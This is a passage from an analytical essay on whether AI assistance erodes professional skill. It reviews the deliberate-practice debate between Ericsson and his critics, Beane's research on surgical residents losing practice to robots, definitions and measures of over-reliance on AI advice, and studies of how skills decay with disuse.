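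Macnamara and Maitra also asked the students how much of their practice a teacher had designed, which the Berlin researchers had not done. Teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance, about the same as solitary practice, and the students rated it slightly less relevant to improving (9.4 out of 10, compared with 9.9). These results fit poorly with the strict definition of deliberate practice, which requires a teacher to design it. However, all these students had teachers, and a student who plans her own session is probably still using what her teacher taught her, so the study cannot show how well she would have done without one.

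### The dispute over the definition

Ericsson and Harwell replied that the meta-analysis had measured "structured practice" rather than deliberate practice. As examples, they cited a study of nursing education that counted hours at lectures and seminars, and a study of athletes that included hours spent watching their sport on television.

Ericsson (2016), in *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice*, had already objected that a similar meta-analysis of sport, by adding up all hours of practice, treated them as equally useful. In a study of middle-distance runners, total practice hardly predicted performance, with a correlation of 0.12. But when researchers reanalysed the men's data, they found that particular kinds of training, such as weight training for power, distinguished national runners from regional and club runners.

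For their own analysis, Ericsson and Harwell kept a correlation only if the study measured reproducibly superior performance, the practice aimed to improve that performance, and people practised alone or with individual supervision. Of the 157 correlations, 14 met all three criteria. These averaged 0.54, so practice explained 29% of the variance in performance.

Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error, which makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for the practice estimates and 0.8 for the performance measures, where 1 means no random error. Dividing 29% by the product of the two gave 61%, which would support the claim that practice accounts for most of the differences.

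Hambrick and colleagues answered that Ericsson had kept changing the definition of deliberate practice. In 1993 he and his co-authors wrote that a teacher designs the activities. In 1998 he wrote that the designer could be a teacher "or the performers themselves", and his later articles sometimes required a teacher and sometimes did not. When he first responded to the meta-analysis, he rejected 87 of its 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously used as evidence for deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell then classed eight correlations as measures of deliberate practice, seven of them from studies Ericsson had rejected.

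Hambrick and colleagues also questioned the correction for measurement error. Ericsson had earlier reported reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 or higher for practice estimates. Using 0.8 for both measures lowers the share of performance differences that practice explains from 61% to 46%. Hambrick and colleagues added that, even in Ericsson and Harwell's analysis, teacher-guided practice predicted performance no better than purposeful practice. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.51, a difference that chance could easily explain.

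Watching television is not deliberate practice, so a meta-analysis that includes it will probably underestimate the effect of focused training. But Ericsson and Harwell discarded more than 90% of the correlations using criteria they set after the results were public, and Ericsson had applied stricter criteria only a few years earlier. Practice probably explains somewhere between the meta-analysis's 20 to 24% and their 61% of the variation in performance in music, games and sport, depending on what counts as practice.

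The dispute leaves very little evidence about professional work. The meta-analysis included seven correlations from the professions, and Ericsson and Harwell accepted none of them.

### Why a small share can hide a large effect

Even if practice explains only 1% of the differences between professionals, losing it could still do them serious harm. Suppose that each hour of practice raises a radiologist's score on a skill test by 0.05 points. Total hours vary across a group of radiologists with a standard deviation of 50, so a typical radiologist is about 50 hours above or below the average. These differences in practice produce a standard deviation of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points in the scores.

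Everything else that affects the scores, such as ability and schooling, contributes a standard deviation of 20 points and is unrelated to hours of practice. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so practice contributes 6.25 and everything else contributes 400. Practice therefore explains 6.25 ÷ 406.25, or about 1.5%, of the variance.

Suppose one radiologist practices for 500 fewer hours than she otherwise would have. Her score is 25 points lower as a result, which is more than one standard deviation (about 20.2 points). If she would otherwise have scored exactly average, and the scores follow a bell curve, about 89% of her colleagues now score higher.

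Practice explains so little in this example because the radiologists have all done similar amounts of it. If their hours varied with a standard deviation of 500 instead of 50, the same gain of 0.05 points per hour would explain 61% of the variance. (The match with Ericsson and Harwell's figure is a coincidence.) If new software reduced every radiologist's practice by 500 hours, all their scores would be 25 points lower, but practice would still explain 1.5% of the differences between them, so a study that compared colleagues with one another would not detect the loss.

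The example assumes that practice causes the gain and that each hour adds roughly the same amount. Correlations cannot establish causation, because people who are good at something may practise it more. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large twin study in which about half of the variation in music practice was heritable, so the same inherited aptitude might lead people both to practise and to play well. Experiments that train some people and not others provide better evidence. Macnamara et al. left such experiments out because they were studying differences in how much practice people had accumulated.

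The assumption of a roughly constant gain is harder to defend. A change of 500 hours is ten times the standard deviation in the example, so data on these radiologists could not show what happens so far from the average. Gains also tend to shrink as people become more skilled. Krampe and Ericsson's older expert pianists averaged 57,739 hours of solitary practice, compared with 17,927 for the young experts, yet they played no better. Age probably offset some of the benefit, and Ericsson and Harwell note that much of the later practice only maintained the pianists' existing skill. Even so, an expert who misses 500 hours may lose much less than 25 points, whereas a beginner, who is still improving quickly, may lose more.

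The calculation is also about practice that a person never does, so it cannot show whether an expert who practiced long ago will lose the skill she gained.

### The claim that the argument about AI needs

The concern that AI assistance erodes skill depends on the claim that people need practice to gain and keep a skill, not on the stronger claims that practice can make anyone an expert or that it explains why one radiologist is better than another. Macnamara, who spent years disputing Ericsson's larger claims, could therefore later argue without contradiction that AI assistance may damage experts' skill.

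Both camps accept the strong evidence that people need practice to gain a skill, but there is less evidence that they need it to keep one. Besides the older pianists, whose recent practice best predicted how well they played, Ericsson and Harwell cite research by Neil Charness and colleagues on chess. Older players' ratings depended particularly on recent practice, and depended less on total career practice than young players' ratings did. In both cases, keeping their skill could have led people to practice more, rather than the reverse.

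The argument also doesn't depend on Ericsson's strict definition of deliberate practice, which requires a teacher to design the exercises. Practice that people directed themselves predicted performance about as well. This matters because few professionals have such a teacher, and if only teacher-designed practice built skill, most of them would have little practice for AI to take away. Simply taking part in an activity also seems to help. In eight studies that allowed a comparison, hours of purposeful or deliberate practice correlated with performance at 0.51, and hours of what Ericsson called naïve practice, such as playing games with friends or just doing one's job, correlated at 0.39.

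The argument holds only if the work AI takes over gave people useful practice. If a radiologist stopped improving years ago and reads scans out of habit, letting software do some of the reading will not deprive her of much further improvement. She could still lose skill, though, if the routine reading was keeping her at her current level.

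## The argument that AI erodes expertise, and where professionals get their practice

The worry that AI assistance erodes expertise rests on five premises:

1. People gain and keep a high level of skill through effortful practice with feedback.
2. Professional work and training supply some of that practice.
3. Relying on AI removes it.
4. Nothing else replaces it.
5. The work still requires the lost skill.

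If the first four are true, experienced professionals who rely on AI will get worse at working without it, and beginners will never become as good as their predecessors. Whether that matters depends on the fifth.

People who reject the conclusion reject different premises. A hospital that has its radiologists read old mammograms with known diagnoses every month is acting as if premise 4 is false, because it supplies the practice another way. A software company that expects its product to outperform every radiologist and never fail is assuming that premise 5 is false.

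The psychologist Brooke Macnamara, one of Ericsson's leading critics, and several colleagues made much the same argument in 2024. They also gave a reason to expect AI to do more damage than older automation. When people stop using a skill, they tend to lose its cognitive parts, such as keeping track of a situation and deciding what to do next, faster than its physical parts. An autopilot follows fixed rules and usually switches off outside normal conditions, leaving the decisions to the pilots. Developers design AI assistants to recognise patterns, predict outcomes and recommend actions, which are the parts of a skill that people tend to lose fastest.

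Macnamara and her colleagues also thought that experts might not notice their loss of skill. Someone who gave up the violin ten years ago expects to be rusty, but a surgeon who works with AI has no such reason to suspect a decline, because she never stopped operating and her operations keep going well.

In 2024 this was a prediction. Macnamara and her colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill, so they argued from studies of disuse and automation. People who have given up a task are an imperfect model for a radiologist who still examines every image with AI assistance. The claim that cognitive skills fade fastest also does not fit well with Krampe's study of pianists, in which practice seemed to protect only skills that demanded speed. But both may be right, since Krampe was studying the effects of age, while Macnamara was concerned with disuse.

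Cash and colleagues, who include Macnamara, restated the argument in 2026 with more confidence about beginners than about experts. They consider it almost certain that people who hand their practice to AI will acquire less skill, but write only that relying on AI "might" cause an existing skill to decay. They expect the harm to be limited to the skills people hand over, not their basic abilities, and to be worst when people hand over the thinking entirely. They leave open whether people who were highly skilled before AI arrived will lose less than others.

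All of this assumes that ordinary work gives people useful practice in the first place, and Ericsson doubted that it does.

### Ericsson on medical practice

In 2006, Ericsson listed tasks at which professionals seem to get worse over their careers. General physicians' diagnoses from heart sounds and X-rays and auditors' evaluations become less accurate and less consistent with time since formal training. Two years later, Ericsson wrote that nurses and general physicians do not improve with experience at many measurable activities.

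He blamed the automaticity that sets in once people can do a job acceptably. A tennis player, he wrote, will not improve her backhand volley by playing more games. A coach can give her easy volleys, then harder and less predictable ones, and finally work them into a game. Similarly, how much college students type each day has almost no relation to how fast they type in a test, but special training and efforts to type faster do predict their speed.

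If a doctor's ordinary work is like playing more games, premise 3 is false for most experienced professionals, because they stopped doing deliberate practice years before AI assistance was available.

Ordinary work may lack feedback, as the example of heart sounds suggests. A general physician who hears a murmur, decides it is harmless and sends the patient home may not learn for years, if ever, whether she was right. She can repeat the task thousands of times without finding out which of her habits are bad.

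### Years in practice and quality of care

The 2005 review by Choudhry and colleagues, in which doctors' performance more often fell than rose with experience, is weaker support for Ericsson than it seems, because most of the outcomes it covered were not skills in his sense. Twelve evaluations tested knowledge, and in all twelve the more experienced doctors knew less. Another 43 examined whether doctors followed current standards for screening, prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and in 30 of these the more experienced doctors did worse on at least some measures. Only seven measured patient outcomes. Four linked experience with worse results on at least some measures, and three found no link. In the study the reviewers considered strongest, of 39,007 heart attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated.

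A doctor can do badly on most of these measures without having lost any skill. For example, one study asked doctors which treatments helped people survive a heart attack. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had supported and less likely to believe in those that trials had discredited. An older doctor who still trusts a discredited drug has outdated knowledge, but she may read X-rays as well as she ever did.

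Choudhry and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that doctors acquire their methods during training and may not regularly update them. The difference between older and younger doctors could also be generational. Many older doctors trained before evidence-based medicine became standard, so today's young doctors may not decline in the same way. Choudhry and colleagues added that experienced doctors might have better judgement in complex cases or be better diagnosticians, and that nobody had rigorously assessed this. So although the review is good evidence that experience does not keep doctors up to date, it is weak evidence that experience does not improve their judgement. Judgement in complex cases and diagnostic skill are what AI is most likely to take over when it advises on a diagnosis.

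More recent research suggests the answer depends on the kind of work. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 observational studies with a combined sample of 7.3 million. In the 14 studies of surgery, older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, although the results for operative mortality were inconsistent. In the three studies of medical care, younger physicians' patients were less likely to die.

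Feedback might explain the difference between surgeons and physicians. A surgeon who cuts a blood vessel sees the bleeding at once, while a physician who chooses the second-best drug may never find out. Medical guidelines may also change faster than surgical technique, and hospitals may give older surgeons different patients. Heybati and colleagues rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias, so the pattern is only suggestive.

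### Keeping a skill without improving it

Ericsson's objection is about improvement, but premise 1 is also about keeping a skill. Most professionals stay on their plateau for decades instead of getting worse. One possible explanation is that some skills last, like that of the man who could still name musical notes after 13 years. But these professionals do little or no deliberate practice, so if a skill fades with disuse, their daily work probably maintains it, even if it doesn't improve it.

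The evidence on heart sounds is a problem for this reply. General physicians listen to hearts throughout their careers, yet their accuracy seems to fall. Repetition without feedback may not be enough even to maintain a skill, and AI that took over such a task would take away little deliberate practice.

People probably maintain a skill better through work when they find out about their mistakes, though they may find out about only some of them. A radiologist who receives the biopsy results of the women she called back learns which of her suspicions were correct, but much less about the cancers she missed. Reading scans every day might then keep her good at judging a suspicious patch but do less for her ability to notice a faint one.

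If this reply is right, the competence most professionals could lose is ordinary rather than exceptional, but their patients and clients still depend on it.

### Hard cases in ordinary work

Ordinary work also includes cases that are not routine. Ericsson cited evidence that experts think through suitably challenging tasks and can report their thoughts afterwards. He cited it against an older view that experts in normal situations do not solve problems or make decisions but just do what usually works.

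The hours of work that AI saves are a poor measure of the practice it removes. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 mammograms in a day, and 57 look plainly normal. Most of her practice in diagnosis that day comes from the other three. If AI clears the 57 and leaves her the three, she has much less work but keeps most of that practice, and she could spend the extra time studying the difficult images. If AI instead marks the suspicious area in each of the three before she has looked, she reads as many images as before but loses much of the practice.

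Professionals also lose useful practice when AI takes the easy cases. Hard cases are rarely marked as hard, and part of a radiologist's skill is noticing when an image that looks ordinary isn't. She probably has to see many normal images to keep a sense of what normal looks like, though Ericsson's account offers no way to work out how many.

Hard cases are also unreliable practice because they turn up unpredictably, and another of the same kind may not come along while the professional still remembers her mistake. Ericsson proposed more systematic practice for doctors. Trainers would collect real cases and, with the benefit of hindsight, recreate the original encounter under time pressure. The doctor would choose a treatment and then immediately compare her decision with those of expert physicians.

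Few jobs include training like this. If an employer offers none, the occasional hard case may be most of the effortful practice a professional gets.

### Junior work as practice

Ericsson's objection applies much less to beginners, because work that is routine for a senior is difficult for a junior. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) has to concentrate hard the first few times she closes an incision. A more experienced surgeon stands next to her and corrects her, and she soon does it again. Such work meets most of Ericsson's conditions for deliberate practice, even though people don't usually call it practice.

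Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, describe medical training as a gradual process in which trainees take on harder cases under supervision and become more independent. They worry that trainees will miss out on this process if an AI system consistently supplies the solution. They call the result "upskilling inhibition" to distinguish it from the loss of skills a doctor already has.

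Employers rarely set out to provide this kind of practice. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), the management researcher Matt Beane notes that companies almost never fund or formally manage on-the-job learning, even though people learn most job skills by doing the job. Juniors learn because seniors need their help. Once a machine provides that help, seniors have less reason to let a junior do the work, since she is slower and makes more mistakes.

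Beane describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank that used algorithms to help value companies for mergers and acquisitions. Junior analysts increasingly just pulled raw reports from the software and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them. This saved the partners time and reduced the risk of junior mistakes in client-facing work.

One group ignored the new arrangement, and its juniors worked on the analysis alongside the partners. The work took longer, and the juniors introduced mistakes that were hard to catch, but they learned how to manage a whole valuation. They also discovered that the software packages, which the bank had treated as interchangeable, sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The bank might never have found this out if the juniors had only passed the reports along.

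Juniors may also choose to skip the practice. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a February 2026 commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that many professions promote people for early output, such as the number of papers a scientist publishes or briefs a lawyer writes. A junior who takes the time to master the material may fall behind colleagues who use AI to produce more. The commentary presents no data on how often this happens, but the incentive is clear, and it means that employers who leave difficult work open to juniors cannot assume they will do it unaided.

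### Surgical residents and the robot

Beane's own research gives a detailed example of juniors losing work they used to learn from. He spent two years studying how surgical residents in the United States learned to operate with robots. As he explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he observed 94 operations at five hospitals, totaling 478 hours, and then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 more.

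The surgical robot had four arms that held the instruments, and a surgeon controlled them from a console several feet from the patient. The robot was not an AI assistant, and the surgeon still made the decisions, but using it changed how many people the operation needed.

Open surgery usually takes two pairs of hands. Beane gives the example of Kristen, a senior resident helping to operate on a patient's prostate. She leads the delicate work of sparing the nerves while the attending physician, the surgeon in charge, guides her with his hands next to hers. She then closes the patient and lets a more junior resident sew the final stitches.

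Six months later, Kristen takes part in the same kind of operation with a robot. The attending can now do the whole procedure himself, and he does most of it. He knows that she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. She will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of the four hours. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control by tapping a touch screen, and everyone will see him do it.

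Beane found that residents got ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery than in traditional surgery, according to *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), an article from his university, UC Santa Barbara. The practice was also worse, because surgeons kept correcting residents in public and taking back the controls. Residents who were not operating either watched from a second console or held a tool that cleared smoke and fluid from the patient.

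Residents also learn less from watching a robotic operation than from watching an open one, because they see the instruments move but not the surgeon's hands. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* points out that they cannot tell when the surgeon repositions her hands or presses a pedal to switch between the robot's arms. They have to work out for themselves which of the surgeon's movements produced what they saw on the screen.

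### How a few residents learned anyway

In his 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane reported that very few residents became confident and competent with the surgical robot. He called the methods these few used "shadow learning" because they departed from the accepted ways of training a surgeon.

Some of these residents specialised early, often while still in medical school. They neglected other subjects or their personal lives to get experience with robots, for example by joining research projects or finding mentors who could give them access. Beane thought this would leave them inadequately prepared for emergencies. When a robotic operation goes badly wrong, perhaps because the surgeon has cut a vein, she may have to remove the robot quickly, open the patient up and repair the damage by hand.

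Others rehearsed outside the operating theatre. One resident told Beane that he had watched a one-hour video of a procedure perhaps 200 times. But surgeons often published videos of operations that had gone well, so residents could not learn from them how to recover from a mistake. Residents who practised on simulators became fluent with the controls, which sometimes impressed a senior surgeon enough to give them more time operating. However, the software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening and wait for an empty theatre.

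The remaining method was to operate on patients with little supervision, often in violation of hospital policy. Some residents worked for star surgeons who ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated to departments where the senior surgeons knew less about robots than the residents did, and so trusted them with the controls. These residents were often tense and nervous, and Beane believed they learned because they were struggling.

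Premise 4 was false for these residents, because they found a replacement for the missing practice. But finding it took unusual determination or luck, and no hospital could adopt it as a training programme because it broke the hospital's own rules.

Beane's study is better evidence about access to practice than about skill. He relied on senior surgeons to classify the trainees he interviewed as high or average performers, and professional reputation is an unreliable measure of performance. He also studied top-rated teaching hospitals, where he says surgeons were under more pressure to finish quickly than at middle-tier ones.

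### Giving residents the controls

Hospitals can give residents a larger part in robotic surgery. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, studied a community training programme in Cincinnati that had made an effort to include residents in robotic operations. For six months in 2022, residents estimated how much of each operation they had done and then checked the console's record. They reported on 66 operations, most often hernia repairs. The median share was between 51 and 75% of the operation for senior residents, far more than Kristen's sixteenth, and between 0 and 25% for junior residents.

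The programme had only 13 participating residents, and Yoder and colleagues measured time at the console, which does not show who did the hardest part. A hernia repair is also simpler than a prostate operation, and the senior residents did less of the operation when it was complex (between 26 and 50%). Still, the results suggest that much of the practice Beane's residents lost depended on how their hospitals used the robot, and that a programme can restore some of that practice if it accepts slower operations.

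That may become harder as the robots improve. Beane wrote on Robohub, a robotics website, that many experienced surgeons expected machines to take over relatively routine parts of an operation, letting one surgeon run several operations at once. He did not see how this would help trainees. Surgeons have traditionally given beginners the easier steps first, such as the last stitches Kristen left to her junior colleague, and those may be among the first steps a machine can do.

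## What counts as over-reliance

Kristen, the surgical resident, lost her practice because the attending kept the controls. A professional with an AI assistant usually has more say, because she can decide case by case how much to rely on it. Whether she relies on it too much depends on what she wants from her work. She can fall short of any of three standards:

1. Accuracy now. She follows the AI's advice where her own judgement would have been better.
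2. Learning. She takes help where her own effort would have taught her something.
3. Independence. She can no longer do the work acceptably without the tool.

Research on over-reliance has mostly studied accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that over-reliance is commonly defined as adopting a system's incorrect output, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. They use "overdependence" for a long-term habit of substituting AI for one's own judgement and learning, and note that each can occur without the other. *Brainrot* (2026) instead defines over-reliance as excessive dependence on generative AI "at the expense of one's own capabilities". Two studies that report over-reliance may therefore have measured different things.

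### Accuracy now

Most experiments score each piece of advice separately. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this scoring can lead to contradictions. In many experiments, people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more often. But the usual scoring attributes most of their losses to accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

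Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the AI's answer and the person's own first answer, and makes the best possible use of them. They define reliance only for cases in which the two answers differ, since otherwise nobody can tell which one the person followed. If *a* is the final decision, *y*(AI) the AI's answer and *y*(H) the person's own, the reliance level is the probability

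γ = Pr[*a* = *y*(AI) | *y*(AI) ≠ *y*(H)].

γ is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. She over-relies if her γ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 mammograms, and exactly one of them is right each time. Twenty of the images show scars from old surgery, which make the AI less accurate. The AI is correct on 5 of these and she is correct on 15. Of the other 80 images, the AI is correct on 70 and she is correct on 10. She can see the scars but has no other way to tell which answer is correct. Her best policy is to overrule the AI on the scarred images and follow it on the rest, which gives her 15 + 70 = 85 correct answers and a reliance level of 80%.

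If she follows the AI every time, she over-relies and gets 75 right. If she follows it on 80 images picked at random, she relies on it the right amount but can expect only 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 correct answers. Overruling an AI now and then to feel independent can therefore produce worse results than always following it. Guo and colleagues call the 10 answers she loses by always following the AI a reliance loss, and the 20 she loses by overruling it on the wrong images a discrimination loss.

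Even when the radiologist follows the best policy, she accepts wrong advice on ten images. The usual scoring would count these as over-reliance, although nothing she could see indicated that the advice was wrong.

Fok and Weld (2023) similarly distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy in *In Search of Verifiability*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) is stricter and argues that someone who follows a more accurate system on every decision may perform well, but her reliance is not appropriate because she is merely complying. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, though, complying gives her the most accurate results available. The objection to complying makes more sense if she also wants to be able to catch the system's mistakes or work without it.

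Relying on a poor system is harder to defend. Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments on imperfect automation in 2007 and found that the automation did more harm than good when its accuracy was below about 70%, at least under a heavy workload. Some people kept relying on systems below that threshold even though they would have done better without them.

### Where the standards conflict

Suppose the AI is more accurate than the radiologist on every kind of image, and she accepts all its marks. She does well by the accuracy standard but may fail the learning standard, because she never commits to an answer and so never finds out what she would have missed. If her own searching gets worse over the years, she will eventually fail the independence standard too. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each decision to defer to usually correct advice makes sense by itself,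 but together these decisions take away the practice that would have made the person an expert.

In Taib and colleagues' test, British screening readers using AI missed cancers that they had found without it. They over-relied on the AI by the accuracy standard, but they could still work independently.

Using AI in a way that improves accuracy does not necessarily give people practice. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of whether an AI's explanations help people make decisions. The explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform both the people alone and the AI alone in only five tests, and in all five they let people check the AI's answer. In one of these, people had to decide whether a maze had a route to the exit. The AI highlighted a route, so they could check it quickly instead of searching for one. This divides the work efficiently, but someone who checks routes gets little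 practice at finding them.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that experts should defer to AI only provisionally and keep looking for reasons to overrule it, such as a case unlike those it was trained on. It claims this would preserve their skill. The practice would probably maintain their judgement about when the AI fails, but it might do less for their ability to work out the answer themselves.

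### Automation bias, complacency, offloading and delegation

Over-reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so a person can over-rely on an AI without trusting it. For example, a doctor who distrusts an AI may still accept its answer to save time. Four other terms overlap with over-reliance but mean different things.

Automation bias means favouring a machine's advice even when it is wrong and one's own judgement or other evidence is better. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) gives an example from radiation oncology, where staff used an AI system called RadPlan to plan cancer treatment. Some clinicians began deferring to its suggestions even when these conflicted with their own experience.

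Complacency means failing to check whether a system is working properly, and so missing its failures. A radiologist who stops examining images that the AI has left unmarked has become complacent. If she looks at a wrong mark from the AI and persuades herself that it is right, she shows automation bias.

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to reduce mental work, such as writing down a phone number. It doesn't have to involve a mistake, and writing down the number is over-reliance only if the person needed to remember it.

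Delegation means handing over all or part of a task. People usually delegate on purpose, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues report that most researchers regard over-reliance as unintentional. A sensible decision to delegate can still leave a person with less practice.

AI advice can also make people less willing to use their own judgement without making them less able to. *The Capability Transfer* describes an experiment in which the researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong. People suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when its advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy made people suspend judgement more often and answer more accurately, though they still did so far less than people without AI. The experimenters concluded that the AI had changed people's willingness to use their judgement, not their ability to. They did not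 test whether people defer as much when the advice is usually right, as it is in most professional tools.

### The removal test

Researchers can tell automation bias and complacency from lost skill by taking the AI away. Bias and complacency end because there is no longer any advice to follow or system to monitor, while the loss of skill remains.

If researchers test a radiologist on her first day without the tool, the change of routine alone may make her do badly. But unaided work is also practice, so if they wait several months, she may have regained some of the skill she had lost.

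In a 2024 working paper summarised by National Affairs, Sungwoo Cho found that umpires' accuracy had not fully recovered a season after they worked with robot assistance. Bias towards the robot's advice does not easily explain this, because the umpires were no longer receiving it. Researchers have run similar tests in colonoscopy, comparing how often doctors find growths without AI before and after they start using it.

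### Who relies on AI, and how much

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and alerts her to possible polyps. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used the software and found that their reliance on it varied with their career stage.

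None of the 13 doctors relied on the software alone to find polyps. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, even for tiny growths that might not matter clinically. They described the software as extra eyes, and it made them less afraid of missing something. Mid-career doctors searched for themselves, used the software as a safety net, and had learned to ignore its false alarms. Late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and doubted they added much, and most had stopped using the software. Several tried it again every few months and still found it disruptive.

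The late-career doctors' irritation is understandable, since some studies have found 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them momentary. But a doctor who switches the software off may be under-relying on it by the accuracy standard, because trials have found that it raises detection, although results in routine practice are mixed. She also cannot learn which polyps it would have caught while it is off.

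If other hospitals show the same pattern, the most skilled doctors use the software least, and it is relied on most by doctors who still have the most to learn. Barkun and colleagues warn that delegating heavily to the software may help doctors find more polyps at the expense of early-career doctors' own ability to recognise them.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The researchers chose the 13 doctors deliberately, and two who mainly did research did not fit it. Interviews also record only what people say they do. Barkun and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

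### Why reliable but imperfect AI is risky

People may rely on AI too much because they gain too little from checking it. In the Tuck School of Business podcast episode *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Dartmouth professors Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor explain a mathematical model they developed with their colleague James Siderius. In the model, an employee either checks the AI's work or passes it on unread, and she bears only part of the harm from any error. She checks the work if the AI is obviously bad, and there are no errors to catch if it is perfect. The dangerous case is an AI that is right often enough for her to stop checking but still makes harmful mistakes.

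An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose that checking a report and correcting any errors takes effort that an employee values at $5. An error she lets through costs her $20 in lost bonus and costs her firm $200. If the AI gets 40% of reports wrong, skipping a check costs her $8 on average, so she checks. The firm then buys a better AI that gets 10% wrong. Skipping a check now costs her only $2 on average, so she stops, and uncaught errors cost the firm an average of $20 per report. To make checking worthwhile again, the firm would have to raise her loss from each uncaught error above $50. Shumsky explains that improving an AI can reduce profits in this way. If the error rate fell to 1%, uncaught errors would cost the firm an average of only $2 per report.

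In the Dartmouth model, employees who stop paying attention also lose the skill they need to catch errors, and lose it faster on complex tasks. For those tasks, firms tend to end up with either mostly non-experts who rely on the AI or highly skilled experts who stay fully engaged. Making a skill easier to relearn can backfire, because people pay less attention if they think they can catch up later.

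This result is theoretical, and it depends on the employee escaping most of the consequences of her mistakes. A self-employed accountant who bears all of them herself has a stronger reason to check. The model also measures danger by the quality of the work. A perfect AI would leave people with even less practice than a mediocre one, and it is safer in the model only because nobody would need the skill. Taylor doubts that better AI will make the problem go away, because people will apply it to harder tasks that it does less reliably.

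### Whether people notice

Macnamara and her colleagues expected experts not to notice their loss of skill, because they keep doing the task and it keeps going well. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that people who work through AI can wrongly believe they are repeating a skill that they could not demonstrate alone. Employers can miss the loss as well. According to UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), one company learned that its accountants had lost skill by relying on rule-based software only when a client found errors in their manual reports.

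People underestimate skill decay even when they know they have stopped practising. Dinerstein (2025), in *When AI Takes Over*, summarises experiments from *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay* in which online participants learned to translate Latin, to predict the output of computer code, or to trace a line with a mouse whose controls were reversed. They predicted how well they would do after a break of one, two or three weeks, and then took the test. On average, the decline they predicted was 47% of the actual decline in Latin, 41% in coding and 72% in tracing.

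Neither the length of the break nor participants' initial skill reliably affected the error in their predictions. Older participants lost more skill over two weeks and were less aware of the loss. In another experiment, participants made a second prediction after two weeks away from the task, just before the test. It was more accurate than their first, but they still underestimated their decline by 36%.

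When the researchers asked a separate group to predict how much someone else's skill would fade, the predictions were still too optimistic, but much more accurate than the participants' predictions about themselves. The participants may have been protecting their self-image. They also based their predictions too heavily on their best past performance and largely ignored age. A colleague might therefore judge a radiologist's skill better than the radiologist herself, but only if the colleague sees her work without the AI.

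These were beginners who had just learned an artificial task, and none of them used AI. Experts know their own work far better, so they might judge better. But the participants at least knew they were out of practice. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of how well doctors assess themselves, also reports that people greatly underestimate how much they will forget, probably because recently learned knowledge feels secure.

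Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey worried more about their colleagues' skills than about their own. People can believe that skills fade in general without applying that belief to themselves, so widespread worry in surveys does not prove that professionals notice their own decline.

Some experts notice their dependence on AI while the work is still going well. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a radiation oncologist worried that staff were "slowly giving up the art of what we do", and a colleague doubted that they could cope if RadPlan failed for a week. Nobody tested whether their planning had become worse. Noticing the dependence may not be enough to change it, since some chess students in a training experiment knew that they relied too much on AI and continued to do so.

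## Whether experts lose skill they already have

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have tested people who had stopped using a skill altogether. Their results give a rough idea of how fast an expert's skill might decline if AI fully took over part of her work.

### Skills that people stop using

People who stop using a skill tend to lose it over months. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, covers skills that involve movement, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube. For each month without use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

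Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998). People had lost almost nothing after less than a day without using a skill, but they performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse after more than a year. The average loss was 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to workplace training, reports a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. People again lost most on tasks that required some thought and little physical effort.

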